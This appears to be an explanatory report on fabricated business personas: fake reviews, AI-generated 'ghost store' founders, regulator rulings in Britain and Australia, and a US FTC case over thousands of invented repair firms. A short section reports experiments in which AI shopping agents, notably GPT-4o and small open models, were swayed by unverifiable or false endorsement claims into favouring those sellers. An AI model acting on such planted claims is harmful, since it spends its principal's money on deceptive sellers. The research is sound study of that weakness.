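# Fabricated endorsements, client lists and staff pages in AI-generated business personas

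## What a fabricated business persona consists of and why it persuades

A business persona is the identity that a business shows the public, made up of its name, story, address, people, clients and reputation. Businesses have always polished their personas, and dishonest ones have always made parts of them up. Generative AI, software that produces text, pictures or voices on request, has made this much less work. One person can now invent a founder, a workforce and several hundred satisfied customers for a month-old company. Invented personas persuade because most buyers cannot inspect a boiler repair or a coat before they pay for it, so they rely on social proof, meaning evidence that other people trust the business.

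### One website, taken apart

A hypothetical heating-repair company began trading last month, and its owner made up all the following details on its website. The site shows a rating of 4.9 stars from 212 reviews, with a link to a review site. Under the rating are three testimonials, which are praise attributed to customers and published by the company itself. A strip headed "As featured in" shows the logos of two newspapers. Beside the booking form is a trust seal, a badge implying that a third party vouches for the company. Further down is the client roster, with the logos of a hotel chain, a university and a property manager. The staff page has portraits and short biographies of seven engineers. The founding story involves a grandfather and a second-hand van, and the footer gives an address on a high street.

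The reviews, testimonials, press logos, seal and client roster are endorsements, or signs that somebody outside the business approves of it. The engineers, the grandfather and the address reassure by suggesting that a customer with a flooded kitchen would have someone to complain to.

| Part | What a buyer infers | A fake before generative AI | A fake now | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
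| Reviews | Many strangers bought and were satisfied | A refunded purchase, sometimes with a few dollars on top | A fraction of a cent for the words; accounts and proof of purchase still cost money | The review site, from account and purchase records |
| Testimonials | A named customer would repeat this in person | Some minutes of writing | Seconds | Almost nobody except the company |
| Press logos | A journalist looked into the firm | Copying an image | The same | Anyone who searches the newspaper's archive |
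| Trust seal | An auditor examined the firm | Copying an image | The same | The body that issues the seal |
| Client roster | Large organisations vetted the firm and hired it | Copying logos and writing case studies | Copying logos; the case studies come from a prompt | The named clients |
| Staff page | Skilled people stand behind the work | Stock or stolen photographs and hand-written biographies | New faces and biographies on request | Licensing bodies, or a buyer who asks to speak to an engineer |
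| Founding story | The owner has roots and a name to protect | An afternoon of writing | A prompt | A company register, for the dates |
| Address | There is a door to knock on | Renting a mailbox or borrowing someone else's address | The same | Anyone who visits |

Generative AI has reduced these costs unevenly. It saves the most on work that used to need a writer, a photographer or a willing stranger. Copying a newspaper's logo was already free in 2015, and a language model can't supply a shop front. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes a "cost collapse" in which prompts, templates and turnkey services replace specialist skills, and a faker can retry until the result looks right. Generative AI also makes copied logos more convincing indirectly, because a wall of them is more persuasive next to half a dozen fluent case studies.

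Reviews are the only part of a fabricated persona whose cost before AI is well documented. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021) describes how Amazon sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. The reviewer bought the product, posted five stars and received a refund through PayPal. About 15 percent of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. The seller therefore lost the cost of making the item, plus sales tax, the PayPal fee and Amazon's cut. For a $25 product that cost $15 to make, with Amazon taking 8 percent, the loss was roughly $19 a review.

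*The Role of AI in Online Reviews* (Lerman, Rigbi and Dover, 2026), a study of the review site Trustpilot, provides figures for estimating the price of generated text. The average review there is 33 words long, or about 45 tokens, the word fragments by which AI companies charge. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024, cost $0.0006 per thousand tokens of output. A thousand reviews would have cost about three cents, plus a similarly small charge for the prompts.

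The three cents buys only text, though, while the $19 also pays for a real purchase, which earns Amazon's "verified purchase" label, and for an American account with a history of reviews. Cheap text should therefore matter most where people can post without proving that they bought anything. About 40 percent of the Trustpilot reviews in the study were unverified in this way.

### Why the signal needs a price

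The standard economic account of why such evidence is worth anything goes back to a 1973 paper by Michael Spence. A signal is informative when good senders can produce it with so much less money or effort than bad ones that only the good find it worthwhile. An honest heating company gets 212 good reviews as a by-product of a few hundred decent repairs, while a bad one has to buy them. The reviews help customers distinguish the two as long as buying them costs more than the extra business would bring in. If they cost next to nothing, both kinds of company will have them and customers will learn very little from them.

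Purchased reviews fit this condition poorly even before generative AI. He and colleagues calculated how many extra genuine sales a seller needs to recoup the cost of one fake review, which depends on the profit margin. For a product priced at $25, the seller needs 2.4 extra sales if it costs $15 to make, but 8.1 if it is better made and costs $20. Fake reviews are therefore a better deal for the seller of the worse product, the reverse of what a useful signal requires.

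*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined what happens when a written signal becomes easy to produce, using coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short proposal and a bid. Before large language models spread, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and effort predicted who would finish the job. After the models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring stopped predicting successful completion. In a simulation of the earlier market with no written signal at all, workers in the top fifth by ability got hired 19 percent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. The simulation is an extreme case, since real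 employers still have some other clues. Proposals also differ from reviews, because freelancers describe themselves while a review purports to come from somebody else. But the main protection for reviews was the expense of finding somebody else to write them.

In theory, the collapse is not inevitable. *AI and the Market for Signals* (2026) models AI companies as sellers of the output that effort used to produce, and good and bad senders in the model can still behave differently enough for receivers to tell them apart. A small difference in how the two types use AI is enough to select that outcome. Whether anything similar protects buyers from invented businesses is an open question, though it is still much easier for an honest firm than for an invented one to produce a client who will answer the telephone.

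All of this assumes that the audience notices how easy the signal has become to produce. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, despite the wide use of generative AI. If buyers are as slow to adjust, fakers can produce the signal with little effort and still persuade people for a while.

### What fake reviews do to buying

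He and colleagues had research assistants identify about 1,500 products whose sellers were soliciting reviews on Facebook between October 2019 and June 2020, then tracked those products on Amazon. The products averaged 4.4 stars when recruiting started, slightly more than competing products. In the weeks after recruiting began, weekly new reviews roughly doubled, the weekly average rating rose by about a tenth of a star, and estimated sales rose from around 16 units a week to around 20. The rating fell back within two to four weeks.

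Sellers also tend to cut prices and advertise when they buy reviews, so the rise in sales could have had other causes. To separate these effects, the researchers looked at 74 products whose sellers started recruiting reviewers around mid-March 2020, when Amazon deleted reviews on an unusual scale. These sellers tried to buy reviews but got little for it. Their products' sales rank, where a lower number means more sales, worsened by about 22 percent, while the rank of products that recruited at other times improved by about 16 percent. The comparison group was small, and its products were older and had more reviews to begin with, differences the researchers corrected for by matching similar products.

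After the campaigns of bought reviews ended, the share of one-star reviews rose. It rose most for products that had been on sale for under 60 days, passing 20 percent within two months. This counts against the argument some theorists had made that bought reviews might be harmless advertising that helps good new products get started.

The Amazon data cover sales but not individual shoppers' reasoning. *The Impact of Fake Reviews on Demand and Welfare* (Akesson, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised experiment on shoppers. The researchers asked 10,000 British adults to choose one of five equally priced products on a site resembling Amazon, with a chance of receiving the chosen item free. The consumer group Which? funded the work and had tested the products, so the researchers knew that one was poor, one excellent and three middling. Some participants saw only informative reviews,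 some saw the poor product with inflated star ratings, and some saw it with both inflated ratings and fake written reviews, which the researchers had adapted from real ones on Amazon.

Inflated star ratings alone raised the share of people choosing the poor product by 5.8 percentage points, or 55 percent, which implies a starting share of about one in ten. Fake review text added about 6 points more. With both in place, consumers lost an estimated 12 cents for every dollar spent. One group saw deliberately sloppy fakes, in which a reviewer might admit to being paid, and these did about as much damage as the careful ones. People who shopped online more often were more susceptible. A warning at the top of the search page, with tips on spotting fakes, cut the loss by 44 percent.

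The 12-cent figure should not be applied to whole markets, because every participant had to choose something, prices were fixed, and one product in five was a known dud with heavily inflated ratings. *Misinformation and Mistrust* (Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li, 2024) models Amazon with sellers able to change their prices, and estimates a net loss of about 24 cents per purchase, or 1 percent of the median price. Honest sellers offset some of the harm by cutting their prices to compete, but they also lose sales. According to *How Fake Customer Reviews on Amazon Distort Markets*, UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the same research, unit sales rose by 27.2 percent on average for sellers who bought fake reviews and fell by 4.4 percent for honest sellers. Shoppers in the accompanying survey had a fair idea of how common fake reviews are but almost no ability to tell which products used them, and reading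 the reviews did not help.

People wrote the fakes in all of this work. The sloppy-review result suggests that better prose is only a small part of what AI offers a faker trying to persuade buyers. Producing many fakes cheaply probably matters more, and so does getting past filters, since *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines can tell generated reviews from genuine ones.

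The newest field evidence comes from Lerman and colleagues, who used 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews from 2023 and 2024 to compare the weeks before and after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price. The control group was verified reviews, which Trustpilot ties to a confirmed transaction or experience. After these dates, the average rating in unverified reviews fell by 0.017 stars relative to verified ones. The share of one-star reviews rose by about a third of a percentage point, and the share of five-star reviews fell by nearly half a point. The change came from new models rather than price cuts, which makes sense if the text was already almost free.

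The three researchers interpret this as companies attacking their rivals. The cost of posting a review partly supports that interpretation. On Amazon, a hostile reviewer must buy the rival's product at full price to earn the label, which He and colleagues gave as a reason not to expect such attacks there. An unverified Trustpilot review requires no purchase. However, the three researchers did not observe whether AI wrote a given review, and they found no significant change in the reviews' length or similarity to one another, where one might expect signs of generated text. Trustpilot also removes about 6 percent of reviews as fake. If its filters catch self-praise more reliably than abuse, the remaining reviews would look hostile even if most of the fakes were self-praise.

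### When the buyer is software

Some buyers now let an AI shopping agent choose for them, and endorsements can sway these agents too. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed language models two matched products, added one sentence to the description of one, and raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a claim of over 10,000 customers offset a price increase of about 13 percent, a recommendation from "audio experts" offset about 20 percent, and a claim of 1,000 customers offset about 1 percent. For Claude Sonnet, the two stronger claims each offset less than 2 percent. The models could not check any of these claims.

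*A Cue's Hidden Price* stipulated that its claims were true, whereas *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested false ones in a simulated market where AI agents bought from restaurants and contractors. Some sellers' descriptions included invented awards, or a claim of 50,000 satisfied customers and a made-up quotation. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them. GPT-4o and two small open models sent more money to the sellers making the false claims. Newer models seem harder to fool with such crude claims, though the experiment did not include a complete, consistent persona like the heating company's.

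### Law, platforms and verification

One of three defences against a fabricated persona is the law, which punishes the deceiver. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials (the Reviews Rule) has carried penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation since October 2024. These penalties deter a company with assets and a traceable owner much more than they deter someone whose name and address are invented.

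Platform enforcement means that a marketplace, review site or social network removes the fake or the account behind it. Amazon eventually deleted about 43 percent of the reviews on the products that He and colleagues followed, but took more than 100 days on average to do so, while the median recruiting campaign lasted six days. Platforms also have mixed motives for removing fakes. In a 2024 draft, Gandhi and colleagues calculated that Amazon would lose a little revenue by eliminating fake reviews. In the later version, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) conclude that fakes ultimately harm the platform, but they still find limits to its incentive to police them. Review sites also have no control over the testimonials, logos and engineers on a company's own website.

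Verification checks a claim against a source that the business does not control, such as a company register, the issuer of a seal or the named client. It can make lying somewhat harder again, because the faker must also deceive the checker. But it depends on buyers understanding exactly what was checked. Of the reviews that Amazon later deleted, 98 percent carried the verified-purchase label. The label was accurate, because the reviewers had bought the products, but the sellers had then reimbursed them.

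## AI-made family shops in Britain and Australia

C'est La Vie took real orders from customers. Its operators presented it as a shop in Birmingham's Jewellery Quarter that a married couple, Eileen and Patrick, had run for 29 years. The website showed the pair smiling in front of cabinets of jewellery, but the returns address was in China. Regulators call such a business a ghost store, an online shop that poses as a local business but ships its goods from elsewhere.

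### C'est La Vie

The BBC's *Scammers using AI to lure shoppers to fake businesses* (October 2025) reported that recent adverts for the shop said Patrick had died, Eileen was too grief-stricken to carry on, and everything was 80 percent off. On Trustpilot, buyers described what they received as "lumps of resin" and "plastic junk". Mark Lee, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Birmingham, looked at the website for the BBC and thought it was well done, but the pictures seemed too perfect and too staged to be real.

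Within hours of the BBC's first approach to the company, the website showed every item as sold out, with a note from Eileen about packing the last orders. The shop's name then changed to "Alice and Fred" for a while before changing back. A real widow closing a 29-year-old business would have little reason to rename it after another couple. Nobody behind the shop replied to the BBC or has admitted anything. The evidence that Eileen and Patrick never existed is persuasive, but no court has examined it. It consists of Lee's opinion, the Chinese address, the change of name and the customers' complaints.

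Deanna Newman started the real C'est la vie Jewellery in Ontario, Canada, in March 2024 as a sideline, selling silver and engagement pieces. In the BBC's *'AI scammers stole my business name'*, she describes thanking her customers on Facebook in July 2025 and finding, a few weeks later, an angry comment underneath calling her a scam. A customer in Ireland then called about an order that had not arrived. For about a month strangers wrote and rang to demand refunds, and she told them to contact their banks. Some sent condolences on the death of her husband. Newman told the Associated Press (2026) that the people using her firm's name had tried several bereavement stories, and that one customer was sorry about the loss of her son.

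She posted a video to show that she was a real person and redesigned her website. She says more people now browse it without buying, and she suspects that she is losing sales. According to the BBC, the operators copied her name, but "c'est la vie" is a stock phrase and the two websites look nothing alike, so it may have been a coincidence. Either way, customers who search for the name after the other shop has vanished will find hers. Sunny Pal, who runs a jewellery business in Birmingham, complained to the BBC that the lies also take credibility away from family firms that really have been there for years.

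### One photograph on six websites

Mabel & Daisy, a women's clothes shop, claimed to be a mother-and-daughter firm that had been making "timeless clothing" in Bristol since 2022, but its address was in Hong Kong. Which? ran a reverse image search on the founders' portrait and found it on the "about us" pages of five other shops, where the two women had different names, as reported in *Don't let fake AI images ruin your Christmas shopping*. All the shops had a similar story about a mother and daughter who wanted to make women feel confident, and all the websites were a few months old. Mabel & Daisy did not respond to Which? or the BBC.

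The search worked because the operators had reused the picture. A new portrait for each shop would have cost them almost nothing and probably would not have turned up anywhere else. They reused text as well. The BBC's *Meta accused of letting AI sellers 'run rampant'* quotes the closing message of another shop, Luxe and Luna London, which blamed the death of a partner in almost the same words as C'est La Vie. In Australia, The Guardian's *Meta and Shopify urged to act* (2025) describes a shop with "Sydney" in its name whose contact email belonged to a shop with "Dublin" in its name. Six websites, including one with "Aussie" in its name and another with "London", shared a returns address in Zhejiang, China.

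This could mean that a few operators run many shops, or that many operators use the same kit. Some operators are outside China, even if the goods are there. The Guardian found one "Melbourne" shop that gave a house in Lennik, Belgium, as its address, and another that gave an office building in Amsterdam.

### How the shops make money

In McKoy's *The shopping sites that are misleading customers*, a Which? podcast, the researcher Hannah Walsh says her mother-in-law saw a Facebook advert for linen blouses from Sylvia & Grace, supposedly two sisters struggling to keep a boutique going. Pleased to support a small British firm, she ordered four tops for about £120. The tracking information showed them coming from China, and they turned out not to be linen.

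Sylvia & Grace held no stock and relied on dropshipping, in which a shop takes the order and a supplier posts the goods straight to the buyer. Dropshipping is legal and common, and the furniture retailer Wayfair began with it. The deception is in the persona and the description of the goods. Walsh found the boutiques' products on marketplaces such as Temu and AliExpress, in some cases for about a quarter of the price. The stories of sisters or a widow running the shop persuade shoppers to pay the higher price.

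The shops otherwise use tools available to any small retailer. They attract customers with adverts on Facebook and Instagram, and usually run on Shopify, which rents out ready-made online storefronts. Most of the more than 140 ghost stores that the Guardian tracked in Australia used Shopify. Countdown clocks press customers to buy quickly. One shop, Ivy Luna, ran a "revival sale" for months with a clock that restarted each day. Several sites advertised thousands of five-star reviews, in one case 12,500, that Walsh could not find anywhere else.

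The cost of returning goods limits how much a seller needs to refund. Sylvia & Grace first offered Walsh's mother-in-law 20 percent of her money if she kept the tops, then 50 percent, then 80. She refused each time and paid £26.99 to post them to China. On those figures, which Walsh gave from memory, accepting the last offer would have cost her £24, less than the postage. Justyne Gough, who paid Mabel & Daisy £40 for a dress, learned that sending it back would cost £20, and eventually got a £20 refund. A shop that charges four times an item's price on Temu can refund half and still keep twice the Temu price.

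Some sellers make returns harder still. A Brisbane woman who had spent about A$350 told the Guardian that the shop's returns form required her to declare the parcel's value to customs as under $5. Parcels declared at a higher value would be destroyed without a refund, according to the form. She gave up after four months.

Trustpilot had more than 500 one-star reviews of C'est La Vie and Mabel & Daisy by the time of the BBC's first report. But the reviews are tied to a shop's name, which the operators can change, as Hudson Grace, another shop in Walsh's investigation, has already done. Hudson Grace and Ivy Luna both told her that they were legitimate businesses in the UK, and neither answered her questions about AI images.

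### How much of this needs AI

The strongest evidence of AI use comes from the shop Chester & Claire, which warns in its terms of service that its imagery, stories, characters and boutique locations may be AI-generated to "enhance customer experience". The shop claimed to have traded in London since 2005, but the BBC found that it operated from the Netherlands, sold clothes shipped from China, and used a picture of a shopfront that does not exist. Customers would learn about the possible use of AI only by reading the terms, which do not disclose that the shop's 20-year history was invented.

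In other cases the evidence is weaker, such as experts judging that a face looks too smooth or a detection tool flagging it. Walsh asked ChatGPT to look for signs of AI on several sites, which can prompt further checking but isn't proof. She was more convincing about how the images had changed. A year or so earlier, the people holding closing-down signs might have had six fingers, but the newer images show believable couples and shops. One shop used a picture of a storefront bearing its name inside York's city walls, where a customer might expect to visit it.

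Ghost stores can operate without AI-generated personas. Marble Muse, a clothing website, relied on roses, cobbled streets and a Union Jack, and the ASA ruling against it does not mention AI. Generative AI lets such stores add an invented owner for customers to feel sorry for.

### Warnings in Australia

On 3 July 2025 (the date given by Digital Policy Alert), the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission issued public warning notices about four websites: everly-melbourne.com, willowandgrace-adelaide.com, sophie-claire.com and doublebayboutique.com. It alleged that their operators were based overseas, were not closing down, and were dropshipping poor-quality clothes and shoes. Since the start of the year, it had received at least 360 reports about 60 online retailers.

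The ACCC may issue a warning notice when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of consumer law, is satisfied that somebody has suffered or is likely to suffer harm, and considers the warning to be in the public interest. Unlike in a lawsuit, it does not have to prove the breach, and the notice carries no fine. The ACCC also told shoppers to look for signs such as a ".com" address where an Australian firm would normally have ".com.au", a missing business number, and AI images of the owners, which can sometimes be identified from the picture's web address.

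In its letters to Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and to Shopify, the regulator asked the companies to scrutinise ghost stores and take appropriate action. Five months later, The Guardian's *Online ‘ghost stores’ capitalising on Christmas and Black Friday sales* (2025) found new shops still opening and advertising. Legacare, a make-up retailer that claimed a Queensland headquarters and "42,000+ Happy Women", ran an advert on Meta's platforms showing what looked like an article in the Australian Women's Weekly. The magazine's owner said it had published no such article. By then the ACCC described ghost stores as "scam adjacent" because some send inferior goods and others send nothing.

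Meta and Shopify replied to the ACCC, but the regulator declined to release the letters because the companies objected, according to the trade magazine Jeweller's *Business owner takes legal action over ghost store scammers* (2026).

### Advertising rulings in Britain

The UK's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the advertising industry's code of conduct, issued a ruling on Henry's Boots after examining its Facebook advert and website in November 2024. "Henry" had supposedly made shoes by hand for over 30 years and was closing his workshop and offering up to 80 percent off. The advert included a page from a fictitious newspaper, headed "Henry's final farewell". The man shown in the workshop appeared to be AI-generated. The website's terms offered company details only "on request".

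The ASA got no reply to its request, so its ruling names the advertiser as "Person(s) unknown". It could still uphold every part of the case, because the code requires advertisers to hold evidence for their claims. Nobody had produced any evidence of the handmade boots, the closure or the lifetime guarantee, so the ASA did not have to prove that Henry did not exist. This makes the code well suited to invented personas, whose operators tend not to reply.

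Marble Muse did give an address in London, but the ASA noted that it seemed to be a house on a residential estate and that customers had to send returns to a warehouse in Asia. The BBC's consumer programme Watchdog had brought the complaint, and again the company did not respond. Other rulings concern shops with London in their names. The ASA found that Velora London's website showed a location pin for Covent Garden and that its advert came from "Sophie from Velora London". It ruled against Luxelle-London partly because the shop repeatedly used the word London, when the complainant understood that the business was in China.

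In each case, the ASA ordered the advertiser not to run the advert again in the same form. It cannot fine anyone, though it refers such cases to a compliance team. The ASA's *Buyer beware* acknowledges that similar websites quickly appear when one closes, and that some operators shut a site once bad reviews accumulate and start again under a new name. According to the ASA's *A year in scams*, it received 2,589 reports of possible scam adverts in 2025 and sent the platforms 169 alerts, though these covered every kind of scam, including fake celebrity investment schemes.

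### What Meta and Shopify did

The platforms can take down the adverts and the shop, which the ASA cannot do. After the BBC flagged a group of fake British firms, Meta said it had removed content by six companies. The BBC's article names seven, including C'est La Vie, Mabel & Daisy, Sylvia & Grace and Chester & Claire. Meta also said that it did not allow fraudulent activity, that it worked with the industry group Stop Scams UK, and that user reports were an important signal to its review systems.

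Claire Brown, who had paid Luxe and Luna £73 for two flimsy dresses, reported the company to Meta and got no response. Another Facebook user reported several suspicious firms and got advice on hiding adverts. Briony Cullin, an Australian marketing strategist, reported adverts for 13 businesses and told the Guardian that Meta decided each time to leave them up.

Writing after the BBC's October report, Which? said it had found eight Mabel & Daisy adverts on Facebook and Instagram. It did not say when it saw them, so they may have predated Meta's removals, or the removals may not have lasted.

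Meta describes ghost stores as an "adversarial space" in which operators keep changing tactics to avoid detection, according to Jeweller's *Consumer watchdog issues new warning about ghost stores*. The magazine also cites a Guardian report that user reports of scam adverts on Meta had fallen by more than half in 15 months. The drop could mean there are fewer scams, but it could equally mean that people like Cullin have stopped reporting them.

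Shopify has made a firmer commitment in the European Union, where it has agreed to remove web shops that national authorities report for breaking EU consumer law, or block them until they comply, according to ICPEN (2022), an international network of consumer protection authorities. Britain and Australia are not in the EU, and the ACCC could only ask Shopify to act.

Ryan Billington, a 20-year-old in New Zealand who sells posters, filed a copyright claim in Brisbane on 13 May 2026 against Shopify and two websites, though some accounts make it sound like a test case about fake family shops. *Poster designer sues Shopify in Australia over ghost stores* (Drecksler, 2026) identifies the websites as clutchposters.com and audibleposters.com. Billington alleges that they copied his designs 3,929 times. He says he sent Shopify 45 infringement notices, and that it did not respond when his solicitor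 asked it to remove the sites.

Both sites went offline nine days after he filed, and one day after journalists contacted Shopify, which declined to comment. No court had ruled on the claim when the reports appeared that month. Even a win might not help people who bought from C'est La Vie because they believed Eileen was real, since copyright protects the designer whose work was copied.

### Why the law rarely reaches the seller

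These shops almost certainly break the law in both countries. Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law bans misleading or deceptive conduct in trade, and section 29 bans particular false claims, including some about the quality of goods. The equivalent British provisions are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which replaced the 2008 unfair trading regulations in April 2025. The British act also bans certain practices without requiring proof that they misled anyone, including pretending to be closing down and publishing fake reviews.

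The people behind these shops are hard to punish because, as ICPEN points out, consumer authorities cannot pursue an unknown trader. Shopify may know who holds an account, and Australian courts have sometimes made it disclose this. In March 2020 the Federal Court of Australia ordered the company to hand over the name and addresses of the account holder behind one website. But in July 2025 the same court refused Toyota permission to issue a subpoena to Shopify's Singapore company in a trade mark case. A firm like Toyota can afford to try, but someone who has lost £40 on a dress will not go to court to identify the seller.

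*GhostVendors Exposed*, a report by the security company Silent Push on fake shops imitating well-known brands, found that adverts disappeared from Meta's public advert library once the operators ended their campaigns. Those shops did not pose as small family firms, but missing adverts would also make it harder to trace one that did.

Accounts of customers' legal rights differ. In *Misleading 'ghost stores' haunting Australian consumers*, Stephen Nowicki of Australia's Consumer Action Law Centre said the usual consumer guarantees would not apply because so many of the shops operate overseas. In Pulse Tasmania's *Tasmanian shoppers warned over rise in fake online 'ghost stores'*, Bradley Wagg, the Tasmanian regulator's acting director, said buyers may be entitled to a remedy but the operators often refuse to provide it.

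The buyer's remaining option is to ask the bank to reverse the payment, which the ACCC, Which? and Nowicki all discuss. Walsh considers this the most reliable route to a refund. Nowicki is less sure, because the shop did send something. A bank can easily see that a parcel never came, but it is harder to decide whether a polyester blouse was a bad bargain or a fraud. Sending cheap goods therefore gives the operator some protection.

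Suing the platform would avoid the problem of the missing seller, and Australia has a partial precedent. In *Pokémon Company International, Inc. v Redbubble Ltd* (2017), the claimant relied on sections 18 and 29 as well as copyright, against a website that sold merchandise with designs uploaded by its users. The court upheld the claims, as the law firm MinterEllison explains in *Pokémon wins battle against Redbubble in Federal Court Stadium*. However, Redbubble's customers were shopping on Redbubble, whereas a customer of C'est La Vie saw Eileen's name and would probably not have known which company supplied the software. It would be harder to argue that Shopify itself had misled her.

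### The same shops in 2026

The method has since become familiar in the United States. In *Visual investigation*, for ABC News, Katersky, Charalambous and colleagues (2026) identified dozens of retailers using AI pictures and videos to pose as struggling craftsmen or shopkeepers. Denny Svehla, a Neil Diamond tribute artist from Illinois, bought flat caps from a man who had supposedly made them by hand since 1973 and was closing the following Wednesday. Svehla added a tip, but the caps came from mainland China.

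At least three sites, George's Caps, Henry's Caps and Walter's Caps, had much the same story. When asked, a representative of George's Caps did not address whether George was real, but defended the quality of the caps and objected to the assumption that foreign goods are worse.

Katersky and colleagues also visited the New York address of Aluné, a lamp boutique that was supposedly closing after two decades. The address was between Chanel and Versace on a street of luxury shops, and they found no sign that the boutique had ever been there. On TikTok they found four nearly identical videos in which different middle-aged men, apparently in the same garage, recited one script about making lamps. Using a different face in each video would defeat the image search that exposed Mabel & Daisy.

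North Yorkshire Council's *Increase in shoppers being duped by AI ‘High Street’ scams* (2026) reported in May that the council's trading standards officers were hearing from around 20 residents a month who thought they had bought from genuine UK businesses. The officers made their own AI pictures of shops in Scarborough to show how easy it was. Local trading standards officers enforce consumer law in Britain. Sue Davies of Which? told the BBC that they were severely short of resources and poorly equipped to deal with the scam websites.

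The adverts have also continued to appear outside Meta's platforms. In February 2026 YouTube carried one for a "Viking knit" hoodie from Charmfay Shop, and the ASA again upheld a complaint against persons unknown, who did not reply. Which?'s *Beware the suspicious social media influencers and their 'artisan' wares* reported how platforms responded to invented craftspeople. TikTok removed the accounts that Which? had flagged, YouTube labelled some of the videos as AI-generated, and Meta was still investigating.

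The same year, Seren Cardiff Jewellery used the C'est La Vie formula in Wales, advertising a closing-down sale with up to 80 percent off and blaming the cost of living. Jeweller's *Ghost store scammers an increasingly sophisticated issue* reports that one customer, still waiting for a parcel after several weeks, searched for the shop's pictures and found them on other websites. The site went offline after BBC Wales contacted the company, which did not comment.

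The ACCC's newest measure is a sweep of Black Friday promotions. Kelly (2026), in *ACCC targets Black Friday emails, socials*, reports that it will examine misleading testimonials and countdown timers that run past their end date, and will cover websites, emails and social media together for the first time. Ivy Luna's countdown clock fits that description well, but the threat of enforcement will most affect retailers with an Australian office. Britain is placing more of the responsibility on platforms, which the Online Safety Act already requires to protect users from fraud. The largest platforms will have additional duties from 2027.

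## Premium Home Service and the US rule on fake reviews

Regulators in Britain and Australia rarely learned who ran the ghost stores, but the US government has named the man it accuses of inventing several thousand home-repair firms. On 11 May 2026 the Justice Department, acting for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), joined Illinois in suing a Chicago-area company that trades as Premium Home Service and its owner, Yosef Bernath. The FTC still listed the case as pending in June, so the allegations remain unproven. Bernath did not respond to requests for comment, according to the Chicago Sun-Times' *West Ridge business accused of bilking millions from unsuspecting customers* (2026).

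### Firms at a donut shop and a fountain

The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that since at least 2018 Premium Home Service has created thousands of online business profiles for local plumbers, electricians and heating engineers that do not exist. Each profile had an invented name, a nearby address and a phone number with a local area code, and many had a high star rating. The names usually contained words that people search for, such as "garage door repair", and sometimes the name of the town. In February 2024, a Google search for heating contractors near Buffalo Grove, Illinois, returned Levine Heating and Cooling, with 4.7 stars from 14 reviews and the note "5+ years in business".

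The address given for Horton Electrical Service in Sugar Land, Texas, belonged to a donut shop. Mason Heating & Air Conditioning gave the location of a fountain in the town square of Woodstock, Illinois, as its address. Other supposed business addresses belonged to a wine bar, an indoor golf facility, a yarn shop and a building that contained only an Arby's restaurant and a Verizon store.

The company had over 7,600 phone numbers in more than 250 area codes, and most calls went to agents overseas. When a customer in Texas called Horton, an agent in the Philippines answered as "Horton Electrical". Agents typically promised a technician within a three-hour window for a fee of $49 to $149, or sold an annual membership for about the same price. The company then looked for a contractor willing to go, and sometimes nobody came. One Illinois customer paid a contractor $175, on top of his membership,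 for 10 to 15 minutes' work on a floor-heating thermostat. Soon after, he smelled burning and found the wall hot and smoking.

The government says well over 100,000 customers were deceived and paid tens of millions of dollars. *Phantom Fixers*, an investigation by the Minnesota television station KARE 11, drew on leaked company data showing more than $79 million in revenue between 2018 and 2023. Minnesota accounted for at least 10,000 customers and $6 million, or roughly $600 per customer. That is several times the membership fee, so the company probably also collected money for repairs.

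Published counts of the profiles differ. The Department of Justice attributes a figure of over 15,000 to the complaint, which contains only the word "thousands". KARE 11 found more than 7,000 listings and nearly 16,000 phone numbers in the leaked data. The Department's figure is close to the phone number count, so somebody may have swapped the totals for listings and phone numbers.

The firms' business personas had little detail. They needed no founding story or staff page, because a householder with a flooded basement chooses quickly from a list on a map. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, the FTC commissioner Mark Meador (2026) finds it particularly troubling that the alleged fraud deceived customers who had taken the trouble to look for a local firm with good reviews.

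In an earlier case, customers of an unregistered "Horizon Roofing Repairs" complained to the real Horizon Roofing, a Minnesota firm founded in 1976. Horizon's lawyer traced the listing to entities affiliated with Premium Home Service and asked for a restraining order. Premium Home Service's lawyer, Motty Stone, told the judge that his clients were doing "absolutely nothing illegal" and were simply very good at getting listed high on Google, KARE 11 reports. The judge ordered the company to stop impersonating Horizon, but the order did not help the other firms whose customers the company was allegedly diverting.

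### How investigators traced the reviews

Ramseys Electric Company, supposedly of Rogers, Minnesota, had a five-star rating based on two reviews. In one, from around January 2024, a reviewer named Lance Smith described a team that was "highly skilled, punctual, and provides exceptional service". The FTC found that Lance Smith had posted 28 more five-star reviews of electrical contractors around the country at about the same time. Premium Home Service had invented all 29 firms, and its customer database had no record of him.

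The reviews closely resemble one another. Reviewers described the teams at Lexingtons Electric & AC Repairs in Massachusetts, Rosevilles Electric in Minnesota and Roanokes Electrical & AC Repairs in Texas as "highly skilled", expert and reliable. The "owners" of all three firms replied at around the same time, and the Roanokes owner called Lance Smith "James" when thanking him for his fantastic review. Another reviewer, "katie bug", praised four invented heating firms in Wisconsin and Washington State that January.

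Some reviewer profiles used photos of real people. Adani Electrical Services, whose address was the wine bar, had five-star reviews from "Rory Kendall" and "Betty Curtis". Their pictures showed a professor at a North Carolina university and a former executive of a company in Virginia. According to the Department of Justice, whoever made the profiles took such pictures from the staff directories of unrelated websites.

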